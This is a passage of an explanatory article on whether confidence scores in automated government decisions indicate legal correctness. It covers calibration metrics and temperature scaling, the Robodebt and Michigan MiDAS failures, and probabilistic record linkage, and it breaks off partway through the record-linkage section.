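# Confidence, Explanation and Legal Correctness in Automated Administrative Decisions

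## What confidence scores measure and what makes a determination lawful

Automated administrative decision-making is the use of computer systems by public bodies to decide, or help decide, questions about people's rights and duties. Benefit agencies, tax offices, land registries and election authorities all use such systems. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian federal agencies, applies the term both to programs that calculate a payment from a statutory formula and to programs that learn from past data. The term includes programs that make the decision, recommend one to an official, summarise the file or only gather facts.

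A determination is a decision by a public body that settles someone's right, duty, status or entry in a register. Many systems attach a confidence score to their output, a number intended to show how certain the output is. Others issue only the result, which looks certain because no doubt is indicated. Whether a system's apparent certainty is evidence that a determination is lawful depends on what the score measures and what the law requires of the decision.

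### One application from intake to appeal

In an invented case, a woman whose working hours have fallen applies for a housing benefit. She enters her rent and earnings on a web form and uploads a payslip. The agency's database and the tax register share no identity number, so a program compares names, dates of birth and addresses. It gives each candidate tax record a match score and copies last year's income from the best match into her file.

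A rule engine, a program that applies if-then conditions written in advance by lawyers and programmers, compares the household's income with the legal limit. But her brother stays with her for half of each week, and whether he belongs to the household is hard to reduce to a formula. The agency uses a classifier for that question, a program that has learned from past files to sort new ones into categories. The classifier returns "one household" with a confidence of 0.95, so the rule engine adds the brother's wages to hers and returns a refusal.

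The system automatically decides cases with confidence scores above the agency's threshold of 0.90 and sends those below it to a person. At 0.95, the refusal goes out at once. At 0.80, an official would have opened the file and found "one household" already on the screen. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides automatically. Deferral means withholding a decision, either to ask for more facts or to obtain a human decision. A higher threshold lowers coverage and requires more staff, so setting it is a budget decision as well as a legal one.

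The woman then receives a notice of the outcome, which should also give the reasons and explain how to appeal. If she appeals on the merits, a second official or a tribunal considers the facts and the law afresh. The result depends on who lives in the household and what they earn, and the confidence score of 0.95 carries no legal weight.

### The elements of legal correctness

A determination is legally correct when the public body had the legal authority to make it, based it on true facts, properly applied a lawful rule to those facts, and followed the procedure and gave the reasons that the law requires. Administrative law differs between countries, but most of it falls into these categories.

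Everything else in a determination depends on the facts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that Australian administrative law requires reliable and relevant information. The federal Privacy Act adds a duty to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, up to date and complete. The income in the example could match the tax record exactly and still misstate what the woman earns now.

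A program can apply a rule without error and still go wrong if the rule in the code differs from the one in the statute. Matching the statute is harder when it gives the official discretion, for example by offering a choice between several outcomes or asking whether someone is a "fit and proper person", because the decision-maker must then weigh the circumstances. In 2004, Australia's Administrative Review Council took the view that systems that make decisions, rather than help an official make them, are generally suitable only for decisions without discretion. It was concerned that code would fix in advance a choice that parliament had left open, which lawyers call fettering. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that the courts have not yet settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating any discretion.

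An agency needs legal authority both to make a decision and to automate it. *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal statutes, describes how a statute can supply the power to automate. The statute must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible, and it typically treats the system's decision as that person's own. The same guidance says such laws usually also require whoever arranges the system's use to take reasonable steps to ensure that it makes only decisions a natural person could validly make. If an official may replace the system's decision with another, the law should be clear about what happens next. The office's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises the officials who commission a bill to consider whether the replacement decision is itself open to merits review.

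A decision can reach the right outcome and still be unlawful, most visibly when it lacks fair procedure or reasons. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* compares how lawyers from a range of countries would treat an invented case in which a restaurant owner applies for a pandemic bonus through a government platform. The final page states that she does not qualify but gives no reasons, and she cannot correct the form, resubmit it or get a hearing. Conticelli allows that there may have been good grounds for the refusal, but a rejection with neither reasons nor a hearing is still likely to be open to review, though the details vary by country. If the decision called for discretion, a German court would hold the refusal unlawful for the lack of human involvement alone. British law contains no absolute duty to give reasons, so a claimant there would have to argue from fairness.

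Not every jurisdiction treats automation itself as a legal defect. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) examined accountability, procedural due process, transparency, privacy and equality under United States law and found no intrinsic barrier to replacing human judgment, so long as agencies act with care. Conticelli's comparison is compatible with this finding in one respect, since almost none of the legal systems it covered distinguished between programs that followed fixed rules and programs that had learned from data. A program with a sophisticated measure of doubt therefore gets no easier treatment in court than one with none.

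A defect can have large consequences because a program repeats it. The NSW Ombudsman, the complaints body of New South Wales, has warned that courts may later hold the decisions unlawful or invalid. An agency could in principle compute the right amount in all 10,000 cases and still have every decision open to challenge, because the statute gave the power to an official and no law let a program use it. Legal correctness is also narrower than good administration. In *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, Røhl (2022) considered nine values, including carefulness, efficiency and responsiveness, and concluded from Danish evidence that automation tends to support some and undermine others.

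### Different things called confidence

The 0.95 in the example is a classifier's probability. A neural network first produces a raw number for each category, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for category $k$, and the largest $p_k$ serves as the confidence score. The $p_k$ add up to one for any input. If the categories are "one household" and "two households", the model divides the full probability between them even when half the file's pages are missing, unless the designers provided a category for incomplete files. The score also covers only one step in the determination. Suppose the match with the tax record had a 0.98 chance of being right and the household finding 0.95. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both are right is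 0.93, and this doesn't account for whether last year's income was the right income to use.

A record-match score measures how closely two records agree. A program typically adds up points for each matching field, giving more for a rare surname than for a common one. The scale may be arbitrary, in which case a score of 95 out of 100 does not mean that 95% of pairs with that score belong to the same person. Even a certain match establishes only that the two records belong to the same person, not that the information in the matched record is current or relevant to entitlement.

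Risk scores concern an event, such as an undetected overpayment. If a score of 0.8 is a probability, it means that eight in ten claims with similar features turned out to involve the event. Many risk scores only rank claims by how suspicious they appear. Either kind of score gives an investigator a reason to examine a claim, but it is a poor substitute for a finding about the claimant, because even when 0.8 is a probability, two in ten claims with that score involved no overpayment.

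When a user asks a language model how confident it is, the model generates its answer, in words or figures, as it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. Experiments partly support this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%.

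More recent models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Two models' stated confidence was about as good as a human volunteer's, while five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The questions included spatial puzzles and exact words from novels, so the results apply only loosely to benefit law.

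Earlier evaluations reviewed in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that the prompt used to ask for a model's confidence had large effects and that no method worked best in every case. For some models, though, the stated figure was more informative than the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside several models, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation).

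A rule engine produces no confidence score. It always returns the same output for the same input, as if with a confidence of 1. That certainty covers only the deduction, such as the step from an applicant's recorded income and the income limit to a refusal. If the recorded income is wrong, the deduction is still valid but the refusal may be wrong, and the program cannot detect the error unless someone wrote a check for it.

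### Calibration and how to measure it

Of these numbers, only the ones that claim to be probabilities of being right can be tested as such. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the outputs with 90% confidence, 90% are right. In symbols, if $C$ is the score, a calibrated system satisfies

$$P(\text{right} \mid C = p) = p$$

for every value $p$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, brought the idea into wide use in machine learning after they found that the large networks of the time were more accurate than older ones and much worse calibrated.

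Their main yardstick was the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts the outputs into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose an agency tests its system on 1,000 determinations that fall into two bands.

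| Confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Errors implied by the score | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 720 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 60 | 50 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05. Even with this seemingly small ECE, the system made 80 errors in the 800 cases with a confidence of 0.95, where that score implies 40. With a threshold of 0.90, these are the cases that no official sees. In the lower band, the system was right more often than its score implied, but the ECE counts that gap in the same way because it ignores the sign. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy, which here is 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03.

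As ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, the ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bands. Putting all 1,000 cases into a single band lowers the ECE from 0.05 to 0.03, though no decision changes. The average can therefore be low even when there is a serious shortfall at the top of the scale, where automatic decisions are made.

The Brier score does without bands. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

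$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. A wrong answer given with 0.95 confidence adds 0.9025 to the sum of squared errors, while a right one adds only 0.0025. The Brier score for the 1,000 determinations is 0.112.

Neither the expected calibration error (ECE) nor the Brier score shows whether a confidence score can identify errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple case in which every output gets a confidence equal to the overall accuracy. In the example, that means 0.87 for all 1,000 cases. The ECE drops to zero, but the confidence score no longer distinguishes right determinations from wrong ones. The Brier score worsens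 only from 0.112 to 0.113, which would be easy to miss in a test report.

The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to give right outputs higher scores than wrong ones. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an explanatory article from a machine-learning conference, illustrates the difference between discrimination and calibration with a classifier that is right half the time. Its confidence is 0.9 on one half of the cases, where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.7 on the other half, where it is right 20% of the time. This is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.8 keeps the more accurate half and defers the rest. A manager who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the scores would have no reason to defer anything, since they average 0.8, and would get 50%. A public body therefore needs discrimination to choose which files an official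 should open, and calibration to know how many errors remain in the unopened files, unless it has checked answers it can use to count them.

Calibration, unlike discrimination, is often easy to improve. Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. With two categories, for example, a log-odds of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, or a confidence of 0.95. Dividing by a temperature of 1.5 lowers the log-odds to 2, the odds to about 7 to 1, and the confidence to 0.88. Analysts choose the temperature that best fits a set of cases kept out of training. On one standard set of images, temperature scaling cut a network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

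Temperature scaling changes neither the predicted category nor the accuracy, but it can change who decides a case. For the woman in the example, the classifier would still return "one household", but her file would now go to an official because 0.88 is below the threshold. In the table, the classifier is overconfident in the upper band and underconfident in the lower one. A single temperature can't correct both, because it lowers the scores in both bands if it is above 1 and raises them in both if it is below 1.

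### Calibrated to what?

Every figure in the table depends on someone having marked each case as right or wrong against a reference label, the answer treated as correct. The label may be a category that a human coder assigned, the decision an official made at the time, or the result when a second official decides the case again. Any of these may differ from what the law requires.

Suppose the agency trained its classifier on past files decided by officials whose manual counted anyone who slept in the home three nights a week as a member of the household. Under the statute, however, membership depends on whether people share their living costs. The classifier can learn the manual's test very well, and its score of 0.95 can be perfectly calibrated as a prediction of what officials would have decided, meaning that they would have recorded "one household" in 95 of 100 such files. That finding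 is still wrong in law in every file where the residents do not share living costs. Training on more files decided under the manual would increase the classifier's confidence without correcting the legal error.

Labels can also be noisy even if officials do not all make the same mistake. Coglianese and Lai cite US disability benefits, where results differ markedly from one official to another. They reasonably use this as an argument for automation, but it also means that a system's measured accuracy could depend on which official's decisions it is tested against.

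Calibration also depends on the population, because the probability in its definition is an average over a body of cases. Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used for fitting and those that come later are drawn from the same distribution. When the mix of cases changes, for example after a rise in unemployment or an amendment of the statute, the old figures are no longer justified. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated under such shifts. According to ICLR Blogposts, keeping a model calibrated through such changes remains an open problem.

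Even with a stable population, confidence scores can be accurate on average but too high for a particular group. If a system makes 1,000 determinations, each with a score of 0.90, and 900 are right, its scores are perfectly calibrated overall. But if 900 of the claimants have a regular salary and the system is right about 828 of them, it is right about only 72 of the 100 with irregular earnings. Claimants with irregular earnings then face a 28% chance of error, although their scores imply 10%.

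An agency can partly assess its real error rate by having experts decide a sample of finished cases again, which provides better reference labels. But some elements of legal correctness can't be measured by a confidence score for an individual case. If the agency lacked the power to automate, every determination is defective, whether its score is 0.99 or 0.51. A notice without reasons is also defective, however high the classifier's score for the household.

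### Reviewers and reasons

Sending uncertain cases to an official is supposed to catch problems that the score cannot detect. Coglianese and Lai observe that concerns about accountability weaken when a human keeps the final decision, but this assumes that the official really decides. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong, or without looking for such evidence. In the housing case, the official might read in the file that the brother and sister keep separate accounts and still approve "one household", or might see the result on the screen and never open the attachments. Either way, the file would show that a person reviewed the case. How often officials make either mistake depends on the task and on how the system presents its output.

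Reasons offer a different kind of protection because they let the claimant, who usually knows the facts best, check the decision. An explanation can describe the system in general (what it does, which data it uses and how the agency tests it) or account for one decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks agencies to make information about the system public and to be able to explain a decision to the individual or to a court.

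An agency can supply either without the other. Conticelli discusses a second invented applicant, who wants to sell newspapers from a kiosk. An AI system recommends refusal, and the authority tells her only that a licence would be contrary to the public interest. She asks to see the program. Italian courts have been willing to grant access to the algorithm in such disputes. The Austrian answer was that the authority owes her a clear understanding of the factors behind the refusal, which may not require the source code. The Austrian approach seems more useful for an individual appeal, though source code can help an expert find a fault that affects thousands of people.

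In the housing case, a general explanation would state that the system compares household income with the legal limit, takes incomes from the tax register, and refers cases with a confidence below 0.90 to staff. An explanation of the decision would read, "The agency counted your brother as a member of your household because he stays with you three nights a week, and added his wages of 1,400 euros a month to yours." The applicant can reply to the second explanation that she and her brother share no costs, and that household membership legally depends on sharing costs. Adding a confidence score of 0.95 to that notice would give her nothing more to agree with or dispute.

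## Fixed rules that issued unlawful debts and false fraud findings in Australia and Michigan

A rule engine does not indicate how certain a result is, so neither the applicant nor the official can tell its mistakes from its correct results. In the 2010s, two benefit agencies relied on such programs and made very large numbers of unlawful determinations. From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation the law did not allow to demand that people repay welfare benefits. In the US state of Michigan, the unemployment agency used a computer system to find that people had committed fraud, and later reversed many thousands of those findings.

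### How income averaging created a debt

Australian income support depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report themselves. Employers separately report wages to the Australian Taxation Office. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had compared the two sets of records for years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), quotes at length an overview of the older practice by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. Under that practice, DHS reviewed about 20,000 files a year that had large discrepancies. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific pay information.

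DHS designed Robodebt to run without an officer in most cases. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on an investigation into six people involved in the scheme, describes the steps. The program took a person's employment income for the year from tax records and divided it evenly across the fortnights. It then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. Where the average was higher, DHS asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, DHS demanded repayment.

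In an invented example, a warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reports no income. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| On benefit | No | Yes |
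| Earnings assigned by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income per fortnight | None, as she made no claim | $1,000 |

Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. A fortnightly income of $1,000 would reduce it by $425, so the program calculates an overpayment of 13 × $425 = $5,525. DHS also added a 10% penalty to Robodebts, which brings the demand to $6,077.50, although she owes nothing. The average understates her income by $1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and overstates it by $1,000 in each of the other 13. These errors cancel out over the year, but only the overstatement affects her benefit.

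The result depended heavily on the employment dates the employer reported, because DHS often averaged income over that period. With exact dates, the program would have divided the $26,000 by 13 and assigned the worker no income while she was on benefit. But employers needed to report only the financial year.

### Why an average could not prove a debt

A second worker might have earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year but concealed it during the 13 fortnights when she received benefits. Her tax record would also show $26,000. Because the annual figure fits honest reporting and concealment equally well, DHS needed other evidence, such as payslips, to tell the two workers apart. The difference was decisive because the Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. Parliament wanted people to get help in the fortnights when they earned little or nothing.

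Deanna Amato brought the test case on this point, over a debt that SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case* put at $2,754. The government conceded in November 2019, and Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to, so the court did not rule on contested arguments. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes the judge's finding that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned her income equally across 26 fortnights. The government also accepted that it had acted unlawfully in adding the 10% penalty and taking Amato's tax refund.

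The settlement of a class action brought a fuller statement of the law. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia declared that a debt decision was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government assumed that a person had earned more than they reported, solely because it had averaged their tax data. An agency may still be able to use an average if it has evidence that the person earned a constant amount. The declaration also covers people who had been overpaid. If DHS had only the average as evidence against the worker who concealed her earnings, its decision would have been invalid even though the amount was right.

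DHS had also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, an officer had to establish that a debt existed, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove it, for periods going back as far as five years. DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online, and it wrote to former recipients at addresses they might have left years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

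People who replied could be harmed as much as those who did not. Some logged on and confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, without any warning that DHS would average it. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system. Its debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not find the false assumption they needed to contest.

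### A calculation that ran as designed

Some of Robodebt's faults were ordinary software errors. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names. Testers could have found both errors by comparing the program's output with its specification.

The averaging error would have passed that test. For the warehouse worker, the specification requires $1,000 in every fortnight, and the program returns that amount. A confidence score for the arithmetic would rightly have been 1. A tester could have found the error only by comparing the results with payslips or the specification with the statute, and neither comparison tests whether the software works.

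Even a legal review of the specification failed to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the program's business rules and concluded in April 2017 that they accurately reflected the legislation and that the debts were accurate on the available information. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. When the Ombudsman asked about this advice, officials falsely told him that DHS had since changed the proposal to meet the concern. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services staff while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt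 conduct.

### The government's defence and the tribunal's rulings

Ministers defended Robodebt at the time as a way to recover taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it, and said the method for assessing income had not changed. Officials argued that averaged tax data was the best evidence available and that DHS used it only when a recipient had passed up a chance to provide better evidence. In 2017 an in-house lawyer advised that DHS could act on an average "as a last resort". After April, the government also cited the Ombudsman's report in the scheme's defence.

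An annual income total is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even when no better evidence is available. The 2017 advice cited no statute or case for its conclusion, and DHS already had the power to ask employers for the missing figures. Parts of the defence are reasonable, since tax data can reveal real overpayments and an agency needs some way to proceed when people don't reply. DHS had also used averaging before Robodebt, though in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the result was about right.

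The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could decide benefit cases afresh, identified the error early. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Shorten says tribunal members began to question the legal basis for averaging in 2016. They set aside debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. DHS followed the tribunal's orders in individual cases, for example by obtaining other evidence, but continued to average everyone else's income.

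DHS could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier if it thought the rulings were wrong. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, but an appeal would have made the rulings public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official who had run internal reviews at DHS admits that she never read an important 2017 ruling. Individual appeals could not make up for this neglect. In *The Automated Welfare State*, Carney (2023), a former tribunal member, puts the share of robodebts that tribunals corrected at 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

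An outside law firm advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but the Department of Social Services left the advice in draft and did not act on it. When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, DHS could either defend averaging or recalculate her debt on other evidence. It recalculated the debt to zero, which avoided a ruling. The government changed its policy only after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady earnings. On 19 November it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged data.

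### Compensation and reform in Australia

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Murphy's judgment. In 2020 it agreed to refund what people had paid and cancel the remaining debts. The settlement the court approved in 2021 added $112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest, including legal costs.

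Evidence from the Royal Commission reopened the matter. Justice Beach set aside the 2021 settlement and approved another $475 million in compensation, plus up to $60 million for administration and $13.5 million in legal costs, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

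The second settlement also covers misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires officials to have known they were acting unlawfully or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In 2021 Justice Murphy had seen little to indicate that ministers and senior officials knew they were acting unlawfully. In 2026 Justice Beach wrote that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017. The parties settled the claim before trial.

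Legislation has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, agencies would have to explain in plain language how their systems work, give people a clear path to review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions and a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

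As of July 2026, the general framework was still a plan. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had asked the Attorney-General to develop the framework. A Russian-language report, *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), listed what remained undecided, including which systems the rules would cover, what explanations people would receive, how they could appeal and who would enforce the rules.

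Existing transparency duties have had little effect. The Information Commissioner examined 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

Two bills before parliament in July 2026 would change the role of automation in opposite ways. One, which had passed the Senate but not the lower house, would let professional assessors override a tool that classifies older people's care needs. The government had made the tool mandatory in November 2025, and assessors could not change its result even when they disagreed with it. The other bill would let computer systems in the disability insurance scheme exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements, which goes well beyond what the Administrative Review Council considered suitable for automation in 2004.

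### How Michigan turned discrepancies into fraud

Robodebt's main error concerned how much people had earned. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in 2013, also made findings about what claimants had intended. Claimants can be overpaid because they misunderstood a question or because an employer filed the wrong dates. A finding of intentional fraud requires evidence that the claimant knowingly gave false information or concealed something.

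Claimants described the process in a federal lawsuit, Cahoo v. SAS Analytics. When MiDAS detected a discrepancy, such as apparently unreported wages, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account. Claimants who gave certain answers, or did not answer within ten days, received a fraud determination. Some people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to check their accounts.

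The penalty could be four times the overpayment. A person the agency accused of wrongly obtaining $2,000 might have to repay it, plus an $8,000 penalty and interest. The agency could collect by taking wages and tax refunds. MIRS News Service reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

An unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence because the claimant may have had something to hide or may never have seen it. It calls for deferral rather than a finding of fraud. The same problem arises when language models decide unemployment claims with facts missing. MiDAS also had a conventional software fault. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* indicate that a data import failure led the system to accuse people without all the necessary information.

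The appeal process did not reliably catch these errors either. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the agency had not given adequate notice to people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

### What the 93% error rate measures

The figure most often quoted about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, is real but applies to a narrower group of cases. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, for example, attributes it to an audit of the system's flags in general.

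Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraudulent between October 2013 and August 2015, and that the agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%). The reviewed cases were not a random sample. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) states that the first review covered cases the computer had decided alone, and that the agency was then reviewing roughly 28,000 others in which staff had some involvement. Associated Press (2017) reported in May 2017 that the agency had reviewed roughly half of these other cases and reversed about 44% of those it had reviewed.

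| Who made the fraud finding | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement, to May 2017 | about 14,000 | about 6,200 | 44% |

If the remaining staff cases had turned out the same way, the agency would have reversed about two-thirds of all its findings. This estimate is rough because the cases reviewed by May could have differed from the rest, but it describes the whole system better than 93% does.

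The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged, was just under 7% for the computer-only cases if the agency's second decision is treated as correct. This measure does not account for fraud that MiDAS missed. A reversal means only that the agency no longer found fraud, so some of these claimants may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

The difference between 93% and 44% suggests that staff prevented some false findings. It does not measure how many, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. Even with staff involved, 44% of the reviewed findings were wrong. The agency's phrase "some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a proper investigation to a brief look at the file.

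Open Minds reports that the state auditor found only 8% of fraud findings survived on appeal, which would be an error rate of 92%. Appeals are an unreliable source of error data because people who appeal are not typical of everyone the agency accused, so the close agreement with the 93% may be a coincidence.

### The Michigan litigation

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015. It later settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to make that change and related reforms binding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). By August 2017 it had finished reviewing fraud cases and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

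Refunds did not compensate people for what they had lost in the meantime, and claimants continued to sue. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Cahoo allowed them to proceed against agency officials for violating due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes a person's property. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency that people could also seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. The state then settled for $20 million.

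### An unlawful rule and a missing element

Both agencies ruled against people without evidence of a fact that the law required them to establish, which was income in a particular fortnight in Australia and intent in Michigan. The Australian rule was itself at fault, because under it DHS treated average income as actual income in every case. One declaration could therefore invalidate every debt based on averaging alone, and the government could cancel those debts without working out what each person had earned.

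Michigan's legal rule was sound, because a state may penalise people who deliberately lie to obtain benefits. Some of the people MiDAS accused had apparently done so, as the agency upheld 1,462 of the 22,427 computer-only findings. But MiDAS applied the rule without evidence of intent. A court could not separate the true accusations from the false ones by correcting a formula, so staff had to reopen the files.

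Robodebt included a smaller version of the same error. To charge the 10% penalty, DHS had to establish that a recipient had failed to report a change in income, and it treated the averaged debt as proof of that too. The Royal Commission called this an extraordinary assumption. More precise employment dates would have corrected many of the Australian debts, including the warehouse worker's, but neither agency could have used them to determine whether someone had meant to deceive it.

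## Decisions based on matched records: US voter rolls and UK child benefit

Robodebt and MiDAS both started from a discrepancy between records from different sources. Even when such records belong to the same person, one may be outdated or incomplete. Such errors caused much of the trouble in two programmes that governments expanded in 2025. American states used a federal database called SAVE to search their voter rolls for noncitizens. In Britain, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for thousands of parents because travel records suggested they had emigrated.

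### How match weights work

Fellegi and Sunter set out the standard method for matching records that share no reliable identity number, called probabilistic record linkage, in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each field, an analyst estimates $m$, the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to one person, and $u$, the chance that it agrees when they belong to two different people. Typing errors and name changes keep $m$ below 1, while common names push $u$ up. If the field agrees, the pair gains a weight of

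$$w = \log_2 \frac{m}{u}$$

Suppose surnames agree in 95% of pairs that belong to one person and in 1 of every 1,000 pairs that do not. Agreement is then 950 times as likely when the records belong to one person, and the pair gets a weight of log₂ 950, or about 9.9. If the surnames differ, the weight is log₂(0.05/0.999), or about −4.3. The program adds up the weights for all the fields, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. This assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently, which is wrong for a father and son who share a surname and an address. Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-offs for the total. The program links pairs above the higher one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk.

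| Field that agrees | $m$ | $u$ | $m/u$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9.9 |
| First name | 0.90 | 1 in 100 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 1 in 20,000 | 19,400 | 14.2 |
| Last four digits of Social Security number | 0.98 | 1 in 10,000 | 9,800 | 13.3 |

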